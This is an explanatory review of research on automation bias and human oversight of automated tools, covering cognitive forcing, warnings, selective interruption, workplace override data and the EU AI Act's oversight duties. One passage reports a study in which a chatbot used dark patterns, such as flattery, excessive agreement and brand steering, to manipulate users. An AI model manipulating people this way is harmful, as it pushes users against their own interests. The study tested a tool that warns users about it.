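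In a follow-up, *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026) built a prototype for treating chronic low back pain. It copied software that clinicians already used, which predicts how likely each of three treatments is to work, and added five questions. For an imaginary 47-year-old patient, one question was whether age is relevant, given that 50 is a warning threshold. Another was when and where on the spine the patient had earlier surgery, because previous operations lower the predicted benefit of a new one. A third was about the patient's expectation of not recovering. If the patient came to expect recovery, the predicted chance that surgery would work would rise from 23% to 46%, so the clinician might think about changing that expectation before operating. The other two were about the clinician's confidence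 and whether the prediction had changed their initial judgement.

Six spine specialists tried the prototype and thought the questions would do little to help them reflect. They already considered previous surgery routinely, and they thought the patient's age mattered less. But they thought the questions could be useful as reminders at the end of a long day, or for new colleagues who didn't yet know how the software worked. For instance, the software counts previous surgery against a new operation, but surgery from 20 years ago may hardly matter. A new clinician who had to look up the date might realize this.

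The specialists said that a good question should fit the case, concern something outside their standard reasoning, and be possible to answer and act on. It should come at the right time and not demand too much. These requirements are hard for an automated system to meet. When Fischer and colleagues had a language model write such questions, a few referred to measurements that weren't in the patient data, such as haemoglobin levels. A clinician would then have to judge whether the question made sense before reflecting on the decision.

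This study didn't compare real decisions made with and without the questions, so it can't show whether the questions reduce errors. Fischer and colleagues' 2025 paper cites a study of a related design, in which a system showed doctors evidence for and against a diagnosis instead of recommending one. The doctors' diagnoses hardly became more accurate, but they valued the chance to reflect and felt more confident in their decisions.

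### Forcing people to examine a plan

Many AI tools now show a plan of the steps they propose to take, before or alongside their work. In principle, this lets people catch a misunderstanding early, but they can accept a plan as quickly as any other automated output. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether forcing people to think about the plan would help, in an experiment with 214 people on writing tasks such as analysing a long set of product reviews.

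Participants clicked a button to get a plan and a draft from the AI. Three groups had to answer short questions about the plan before they could review the draft. The first group had to identify the plan's unstated assumptions. The second had to imagine changing an important step and work out how the result would differ. The third did both exercises, and a control group went straight to the draft. Everyone then judged whether the draft was ready to use and wrote instructions for improving it.

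The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the task more mentally demanding, but participants considered the what-if questions more helpful. Doing both exercises was no better and may have been worse. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that, for AI plans in writing tasks, it is better to have people analyse the argument behind a plan than test hypothetical changes to it.

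A possible reason is that looking for assumptions makes people look again at what they asked for. If a plan for the product reviews assumes that they all concern the same model, a person can check this against the reviews. Imagining what would happen if the AI took the steps in a different order is less likely to reveal that the present plan is wrong, though it may be interesting. A company that chose between these two designs by asking users which they preferred would have picked the less effective one.

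### Warnings

A warning only requires people to read it. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested a warning in three experiments with a total of 616 people. In a simulated medical task, participants judged whether images of tissue had more dark or light cells. Most groups judged 60 images with advice from an AI and then 25 more without it. The second part matters because people who work with a biased AI can pick up its bias and keep making similar mistakes alone, as earlier work in the same line of research reported (*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, 2023).

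Vicente and Matute report that a warning about the risk of error made people less likely to acquire the AI's bias. However, the task favoured warnings, because people could check the AI's advice by looking carefully at the image, and its mistakes were all in the same direction. A warning about a sepsis alert might give a nurse a reason to check the alert but no similar way to find an error.

Warnings can also influence what people do without making them better at recognising the problem. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested a browser tool, shown as an animated dog, that monitored a person's conversation with a chatbot. The chatbot used *dark patterns*, which are ways of steering people that may conflict with their interests, such as flattering them or favouring a particular brand. The 150 participants planned a trip and did research for a work presentation.

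Without the tool, people went along with 71.7% of the recommendations that involved a dark pattern. When a warning appeared at the moment of manipulation, this fell to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, it was 63.0%, which wasn't reliably different from either of the other figures. With only about 30 people per group, this version may still have had some effect, and the writing may have weakened the warning. Two further versions taught people about manipulation beforehand, one of them with a forcing step, and neither clearly reduced compliance.

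Participants could flag manipulative messages, but 80% never flagged any that used a dark pattern. They flagged flattery and excessive agreement in only 4% of cases, although these led to the most compliance (77%). The plain warnings didn't increase flagging either. Poonsiriwong and colleagues therefore suggest that recognising manipulation and resisting it are separate. A person might hesitate because a warning has appeared, without working out what is wrong with the chatbot's message. This is closer to following a quick rule, "be careful when the dog appears", than to the reflection that forcing is meant to produce, but it seems to have worked at least as well in this study.

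### Forcing that didn't reduce bias

In an experiment published in 2026, Vejandla, Ray and colleagues tested three forcing designs on a much harder kind of decision. In it, 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies with recommendations from a biased AI. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, the designs failed to reduce the effect of the AI's bias, especially among people low in need for cognition.

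The difference from the meal experiment may arise because people there could spot a missing ingredient by looking at the photograph. When an AI systematically overestimates the danger that some people pose, each recommendation can look reasonable on its own, and the bias shows up only across many cases. A person who reflects on one case may find a plausible reason for the AI's recommendation.

An earlier experiment changed the advice itself. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical training read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline and chose whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers randomly varied whether the man in crisis was white or Black, and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim. The AI's bias affected participants' decisions when it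 recommended what to do, but when it only flagged a risk of violence, they kept to the unbiased decisions they would otherwise have made.

A flag takes no longer to read than a recommendation, so this design worked without making anyone wait or write. It gave people a fact and left them to decide what to do about it. But leaving them that decision could also lead them to make less use of a good AI.

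### How prompts wear off

Most of these experiments lasted a single session. Buçinca and colleagues' participants took about 15 minutes on average, but a nurse may see the same alerts for years. People respond less and less to something that recurs without consequence, which psychologists call *habituation*. De Jong warns that people who see the same reflective prompt repeatedly may learn to answer it without thinking about the output.

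People can get past each of these designs without thinking. A nurse who has to wait 30 seconds for the software's verdict can look at another screen until it appears. If she has to enter her own answer first, she can pick "no sepsis" every time and then copy the software. If she has to say whether the patient's age is relevant, she can answer "yes" by reflex. In each case, the software would record the step as completed. With 40 alerts in a shift, the waits alone would add up to 20 minutes.

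Research on computer security warnings gives some idea of what to expect from these designs. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a study that combined brain scans, eye-tracking and field experiments and found that people pay less attention to a warning as it is repeated, though changing its appearance slows the decline. In another study, people were far less likely to disregard warnings shown at a convenient moment than the same warnings shown in the middle of a task. In a third, temporarily blocking a risky action and drawing attention to the relevant information made people two to three times as likely to make an informed choice.

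These results suggest that timing and variety can help, but they don't show how long a reflective question stays useful. Too many interruptions may even backfire. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some researchers have found that cognitive forcing worsens automation bias, and it also mentions alert fatigue among doctors.

De Jong also worries that, even when prompts keep working, a person who reflects only when prompted may never develop the habit of reflecting on their own. If the employer then removes the prompts, that person could be less prepared than someone who never had them.

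### Interrupting only the doubtful cases

One response to these problems is to interrupt people less often. Buçinca and colleagues propose using the strongest forcing designs only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. The system would predict those cases from its own uncertainty and perhaps from what it knows about the person. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) uses information about the person and treats need for cognition as a particularly relevant difference between people.

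The fact-checker that Jain and colleagues tested was much less accurate when its confidence was low, so it can illustrate what selective interruption could achieve. Suppose, as in the earlier example of when checking is worthwhile, that interrupting people makes them check the output, and that this corrects 60% of wrong outputs but makes 5% of right ones wrong.

| | Low confidence | All other sentences |
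|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 280 | 1,638 |
| Wrong outputs | 111 | 125 |
| Errors corrected if people check every one | 66 | 75 |
| Right outputs spoiled | 8 | 76 |
| Net gain in correct verdicts | +58 | −1 |

Interrupting people only on the low-confidence sentences would produce all of the net gain with about 15% of the interruptions. But more than half of the errors are in the other sentences. People might also come to take the lack of an interruption to mean that an output is safe, and check it even less.

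People who know when the system is unsure don't necessarily act on that knowledge. One of Buçinca and colleagues' ordinary designs showed the AI's confidence only when the AI was uncertain, and it did no better than the design that never showed it. A selective system may therefore have to do more than show a number in those cases. For example, it could require the person's own answer or give no advice.

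*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied the last of these options, which it calls *AI abstention*. Participants made a series of personal finance decisions. Some received AI advice on every decision, while others received it on only some and were told that the AI was selective. Participants never learned whether their decisions were right.

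When the AI sometimes abstained, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of its advice, while those who did not tended to accept less. The first group normally accepted less advice as the session went on, and abstention reduced this decline. Wolczynski and colleagues think that self-rated experts get tired of repeatedly comparing the advice with their own opinion, so receiving less advice makes them more receptive to the rest. Their measure of mental burden fits this explanation. People who feel less knowledgeable get no such relief when the AI abstains, because they still have to make the decision.

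The experiment isolates the effect of silence well, since the AI abstained at random and its advice was equally good in both groups. But the advice was always appropriate, so accepting more of it was an improvement. Like the result from Keke and colleagues' puzzles, this one doesn't show that people became better at rejecting bad advice. With a worse AI, self-rated experts might have become more receptive to its mistakes.

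A real system would also abstain mostly when it was unsure, rather than at random, and at least some of those questions would be hard for people too. Someone who knows little about pensions would get help with the easy decisions but not the difficult ones. That might still be better than a confident wrong answer, particularly if the person took the abstention as a reason to ask an adviser, whereas Wolczynski and colleagues' participants had to decide for themselves.

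## Reflection in workplaces, public offices and everyday use

In most of the experiments described so far, a wrong decision had little or no consequence for the participants. When people use automated outputs at work, their mistakes affect other people, and they may have to justify disagreeing with the machine. Workplace records show that some staff almost never override a machine's output, while others override nearly all of it.

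### From under 1% to over 90%

From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. The software based the profile on a person's answers in a standard interview, and staff could change it if they thought it was wrong. Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that staff changed the profile in fewer than one case in 100.

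When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, an alert may appear because the patient is allergic to it or takes another drug that interacts badly with it. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review of the research, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts.

A very low override rate does reveal something about errors. Let *R* be the share of outputs that staff override and *q* the share that are wrong. Even if every override hits an error, staff can catch no more than

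$$\frac{R}{q}$$

of the errors. If 10% of the Polish profiles were wrong, staff who changed 1% of them caught at most a tenth of the mistakes. So either the software was almost never wrong or most of its errors went through.

A high override rate is harder to interpret, because a doctor who dismisses nine alerts in ten may be dismissing only the ones that don't matter. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014), Nanji and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 52.6% of 157,483 alerts. Reviewers judged 53% of a sample of these overrides appropriate, but the share varied widely between kinds of alert. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

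| Kind of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% | 6 |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% | 69 |

Clinicians overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but their overrides were nearly always right for allergies and nearly always wrong for kidneys. Anyone who knew only the override rates would have thought the two kinds of alert worked equally well.

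The same kind of quick judgement could produce both patterns, so they don't show that job-centre staff trust machines more than doctors do. In the job centre, the software gave its answer first, and staff had to act to change it. The doctor had already chosen a drug when the alert appeared, so the doctor's answer stood unless somebody changed it. In both places, it was easiest to leave the existing answer alone.

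Experience may then strengthen the habit. Staff who never find out what would have happened under a different profile have little reason to doubt the software. A doctor who dismisses an alert usually sees nothing bad happen, and after hundreds of alerts may dismiss the next one without reading it. The same habituation may also weaken reflective prompts. The staff and the doctor are both applying a rule about the source, either "the system is usually right" or "it always goes off", and either rule can be accurate.

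Overriding an output also carries a social risk that varies between workplaces. The Panoptykon Foundation, the Polish digital rights group that published the report on job centres, has cited lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the software was objective as reasons for not overriding it. Someone afraid to override an output may think about it carefully and still let it stand.

### When the scores were wrong by accident

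To find out whether staff notice errors, researchers need outputs that are known to be wrong but that staff haven't been told are wrong. Researchers could not ethically give staff wrong outputs about reports of child abuse on purpose, but it happened by accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) analysed the records.

The county's hotline staff decide whether to send a social worker to investigate a call about possible neglect or maltreatment. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to estimate each child's risk of being placed outside the home and of being the subject of another call. The tool converts these risks into scores from 1 to 20 and shows staff the highest score for any child on the call. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the call a "mandatory" investigation,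 and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the tool's database queries had sometimes wrongly returned zero for things such as past contact with public services, so it had calculated some scores from incomplete histories. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues could recalculate the scores and compare them with the ones staff had seen. Their data cover 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding calls that staff were legally obliged to investigate.

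| Calls after the tool's introduction | Share that staff sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| All calls | about 45% |
| Labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, which was too low | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, which was correct or too high | about 30% |

Staff and their supervisors overrode 34% of the mandatory labels, so people in public offices don't always go along with nearly every risk score. They overrode 43% of the mistaken labels and less than 34% of the correct ones.

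The calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15 are better evidence. Staff sent those with underestimated scores for investigation about twice as often, so they must have been using something besides the score. Someone who went only by the score would treat two calls showing 13 alike, even if one of them should have shown 18. Among calls that should have carried the mandatory label, staff investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

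An override rate can't show this, because it mixes outputs people should have rejected with those they should have accepted. The fault let De-Arteaga and colleagues separate the two. Staff also behaved naturally, because they didn't know anyone was testing them.

But the fault wasn't a randomised experiment. It mostly erased history, so it probably lowered scores most for families with a long record, which is easy to see for anyone who opens the file. Staff did less well when the displayed score was too high, and were noticeably more cautious only in the highest range. Perhaps it is harder to notice that a file contains too little to justify a score. Staff may also have preferred a needless visit to a missed case of abuse.

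It also isn't clear that all of the 57% of mistaken labels that staff followed showed overreliance. A child who should have scored 17 instead of 18 may still need a visit, and the tool measured only one of the things staff had to consider. Because the recalculated score is only a prediction, De-Arteaga and colleagues also looked at what happened after the investigations. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that staff had found families who needed help, though the same records might have influenced the social workers. As with refused loans, nobody learned what an investigation would have found in the calls that staff turned away.

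The staff may have reflected, by doubting a low score, opening the file and finding the missing history. But they also heard the caller, so some must have formed a view before they considered the score. A worker who was alarmed by the call and ignored the score would have corrected the tool's error without re-examining anything. Staff apparently corrected many individual cases without realising that the tool had a fault.

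They had still paid some attention to the tool. They investigated 71% of the calls that qualified for the mandatory label, up from 58% of the calls that would have qualified before the tool was introduced. The overall share of calls they investigated stayed the same, so they had changed which families they visited. Excluding families that already had an open case, 21% of visits led to services, up from 18%.

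De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why staff did well. They could still see the original records, which contained the correct history, and had time to inspect them. They had also learned the job before the tool arrived, so they knew how to read those records. The study can't separate the effects of these advantages. New staff who have always worked with a score may not develop the same skill.

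De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations that people had miscalculated. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offenders. Like the hotline staff, they resisted errors in one direction better than in the other.

### Warnings that come after the doctor's own answer

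More recent evidence comes from breast screening in Germany, where two radiologists normally read each woman's X-rays independently. *Nationwide real-world implementation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 463,094 women. For about 261,000 of them, at least one radiologist used an AI system. One feature of the system, a safety net, displayed a warning with a prompt to look again when a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the AI classified it as highly suspicious.

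This combines two of the designs tested in laboratories, since the radiologist answers first and the system interrupts only when there is a serious disagreement. The warning appeared in about 1.5% of examinations, or roughly 4,000 times. Radiologists changed their assessment after about 1,100 warnings and dismissed the rest, almost three-quarters of the total. The changed assessments led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

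Radiologists dismissed nearly 75% of the warnings, which is not necessarily a sign of alert fatigue. Only about one warning in 20 led to a diagnosis, and if few of the dismissed warnings involved cancer, radiologists were right to dismiss most of them. Eisemann and colleagues couldn't yet tell how many the radiologists should have accepted, because cancers that screening misses are found only later. The other radiologist might also have caught some of the 204 diagnosed cancers without the warnings, so that figure may overstate what the warnings achieved.

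Overall, doctors found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, and called back about the same share of women for further tests. Radiologists chose when to use the system, so the groups may have differed in ways the researchers' adjustments missed. The higher detection rate also reflects the whole system, which marked examinations that looked normal as well. Still, the result shows that experienced doctors will sometimes reverse a judgement they have just made, in ordinary work with thousands of other images to read.

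Whether people respond to warnings also depends on how an organisation introduces them. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied this across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. A tool built on an OpenAI model checked clinicians' notes during each visit. It displayed green if it found no problem, yellow for a possible concern and red for a serious one, and clinicians had to read red warnings before continuing. A comparison group worked without seeing the tool's comments.

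Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. Although clinicians had to read the warnings, at first they left more than a third of visits with a red warning unresolved. That share fell to about a fifth after the clinics began to coach staff, track how they used the tool and recognise those who used it well. Over time, clinicians also triggered fewer red warnings, so they may have learned from earlier ones.

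The independent ratings are the more important result, because OpenAI took part in the study and fewer unresolved warnings mean only that clinicians agreed with the tool more often. Patients' reports of whether they felt better didn't clearly differ between the groups.

### What office workers report

Most people who use a chatbot at work leave no record like a hospital's, so researchers ask them how they use it. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at least once a week. The workers gave 936 examples of using it for real tasks, such as drafting an email or looking up a regulation. For each example, they reported whether they had thought critically and how confident they were in the AI's ability to do the task, in their own ability to do it, and in their ability to judge the result.

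People reported critical thinking in 59% of the examples. They reported it less often when they were more confident in the AI, and more often when they were more confident in themselves. Many also said they spent less effort gathering information or producing a first draft, and more effort checking the AI's answer, adapting it to their purpose and overseeing the task.

The survey's link between confidence in AI and less critical thinking needn't be a bad sign, though it has worried many readers. The rule for when to check implies that people should examine an output less when it is less likely to be wrong. Somebody who trusts a chatbot to correct commas but not to interpret a contract would show this pattern. Lee and colleagues didn't know whether the answers in their examples were correct, so they couldn't distinguish well-placed confidence from complacency. They also couldn't tell which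 came first, since a person who thinks hard about an answer may find faults in it and lose confidence.

The workers also gave reasons for not thinking critically. Some said the task didn't matter enough, some lacked time, and some didn't know enough about the subject to improve on the answer. These reasons correspond to an error doing little harm, checking taking too much time, and checking being unlikely to help.

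Surveys can miss uncritical acceptance, because a worker who accepted an answer without noticing anything to question may not remember it as an occasion for critical thinking. People also decide for themselves what counts as critical thinking. Fischer and colleagues have proposed a questionnaire that asks about more specific things, such as whether a system helped someone compare options or notice their own assumptions. They have not validated it yet, and it would still rely on people's accounts of their own thinking, which are unreliable even when people are honest.

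### What chatbot conversations record

Conversation logs do not depend on people remembering what they did. For its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in January 2026. An automated classifier recorded which of 11 user behaviours appeared in each conversation. Three of them involve judging Claude's answers: checking facts, identifying missing context, and questioning its reasoning, for example by asking it to explain itself.

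In 85.7% of the conversations, users built on an earlier exchange to refine the work. This does not show that reflection was widespread, because a user can refine an answer without checking it, for example by writing "make it shorter". The sample also included only conversations with several exchanges, so it excluded the clearest cases of quick acceptance, in which someone asked one question, accepted the answer and left.

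Users were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning in conversations where they refined the work as in other conversations. Even if they questioned it in every conversation where they refined the work, they did so in at most 18% of the others (100/5.6). Anthropic suggests that users treat a first answer as a starting point and keep asking. But the comparison doesn't show that continuing a conversation makes people more critical. A difficult task could make people both continue and question more, and questioning an answer tends to make a conversation longer.

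Claude produced something such as a document, a program or an interactive tool in 12.3% of conversations. In these conversations, users gave more instructions and did less visible checking.

| Behaviour | Difference when Claude produced a document, program or tool |
|---|---|
| Making the goal clear | +14.7 points |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 points |
| Giving examples | +13.4 points |
| Identifying missing context | −5.2 points |
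| Checking facts | −3.7 points |
| Questioning Claude's reasoning | −3.1 points |

Anthropic offers several explanations. Users may take a polished result for a finished one, which would be an everyday example of the fluency cue. They may also care less about facts when designing a web page than when asking about the law. Or they may check the result outside the chat. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, which is a much better test than asking Claude why it wrote the code that way, and the chat would contain no record of the test.

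The log may undercount checking most when checking is easiest. It also misses users' thinking, such as when they compare an answer with what they already know. A request for Claude to justify its reasoning counts in the log as critical behaviour, but the justification is another automated output, which the user may accept as quickly as the first.

Lee and colleagues' survey could pick up a worker who read an answer silently and checked it against a colleague's notes, but only if the worker remembered and reported this accurately. Anthropic's log doesn't rely on memory, but it misses the check against the notes. Unlike De-Arteaga and colleagues, neither group of researchers knew which outputs were wrong, so their results can't show whether people checked the answers that most needed it.

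### What European law asks of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this checking a legal matter. Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, including many of those that employers use in recruitment and that banks use to assess borrowers. The consolidated text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that people can "effectively" oversee such a system while it is in use. Its provider, usually the company that developed it, must supply it in such a way that the people overseeing it can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

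- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

The provisions are law but don't apply yet. They were due to cover recruitment and credit systems from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards that companies need were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Those products include medical devices, so the later date would probably apply to software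 like the nurse's sepsis alert.

Systems already in use before these dates are exempt from the rules unless somebody significantly changes their design, but those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear, so companies shouldn't count on another delay.

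The same regulation weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations once had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now need only take measures to support that understanding. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) notes that stricter requirements remain for the people who oversee high-risk systems. These requirements come from Article 26, which applies to organisations that use a system, known as deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

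The duty to make people aware of automation bias therefore falls on the provider, while the deployer controls many of the causes of that bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call this a tense asymmetry. A software company can design the screen and write the instructions, but it doesn't control how many cases each person handles or how tired they are. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible that deployers must also make staff aware of the bias, because "necessary support" should be read together with Article 14, although this duty isn't written in the Act.

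They also warn that providers may simply tell people that automation bias exists. Based on the earlier evidence, this is unlikely to prevent the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that such a notice wouldn't be enough legally either, because the Act requires oversight to be effective.

Measures against automation bias may also lead people to rely too little on automated outputs. Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act names, and a provider who wants to show compliance has a reason to encourage overrides. The deployer and the people affected by the decisions would bear the consequences of mistaken overrides. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have deliberately accepted this to keep humans in control of decisions.

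### Authority without time or information

Suppose an official has to approve software's verdicts on benefit applications. She has been told about automation bias and can override any verdict without asking anyone, but she sees only the verdict and has about a minute for each one.

Suppose the verdict is always "eligible" or "not eligible", and the software is right 90% of the time. The reviewer knows nothing about an application except the verdict, so she can't tell which verdicts are wrong. If awareness of automation bias leads her to override one in ten, her choices will in effect be random, like the nurse's, and 82% of her decisions will be correct instead of 90%. However carefully she thinks, her authority to override can't improve the decisions. The best she can do is approve every verdict, which is what the law was supposed to prevent.

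Giving a reviewer the applicants' files would help only if she had time to read them. If each file takes ten minutes, she can read 42 in a seven-hour day. With 400 of the software's verdicts to approve that day, she would have to approve about 90% of them without reading the files. She might still do useful work if she could choose which 42 to read based on, for example, the software's uncertainty or complaints from applicants.

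This arrangement may not satisfy the law. She has the power to override that Article 14 requires, and the notice might meet a narrow reading of the duty about awareness. But she can't notice malfunctions or interpret the verdicts correctly without anything to compare them to, so her oversight seems unlikely to count as effective. It also seems doubtful that she has the "necessary support". However, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions time or independent information, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. A deployer could argue that giving an overseer a minute per case is proportionate to the risk. Courts have not settled whether such an arrangement is lawful, because the duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

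The Act requires a separate check in one area. When a high-risk system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have each verified it. There are exceptions, for example where, under national law, the requirement is considered disproportionate for policing or border control.

The hotline staff in Allegheny County had less authority than the benefits officer, because they needed a supervisor's approval to override the most serious scores. But they had more information. They had heard the call, could open the original records, and knew how to use both, and they caught many of the tool's errors. This is one case and not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that an inspector should ask what information an overseer can see before asking what she can override.

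Proving afterwards that automation bias affected a decision will be difficult. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that one bad decision is rarely enough to prove it, because a person can make the same mistake for other reasons. Experts could examine time stamps for signs that people weren't paying attention, and Article 26 requires deployers to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months. But as with response times in experiments, a slow approval wouldn't prove that anyone had read the file.

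Sometimes there is no agreed right answer to compare a decision with. Laux and Ruschemeier describe recruitment software whose provider says that the selection rate for any group should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the software selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test, but it would have passed if the software had selected one more woman. A human overseer might reasonably consider the selection fair, and European discrimination law has relied more on context than on such ratios. If the overseer lets the selection stand, nobody can tell from the numbers alone whether she deferred to the software or made her own judgement.

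Where right answers exist, an employer could test its overseers before anything goes wrong. It could take closed cases whose correct output is known, alter some of the outputs, and include the cases in a training session with the normal workload and screen. If staff override the altered outputs no more often than the others, their oversight isn't catching errors. Staff would behave most naturally if, as in Allegheny County, they didn't know which cases were tests, but unlike there, no real family would depend on the result.
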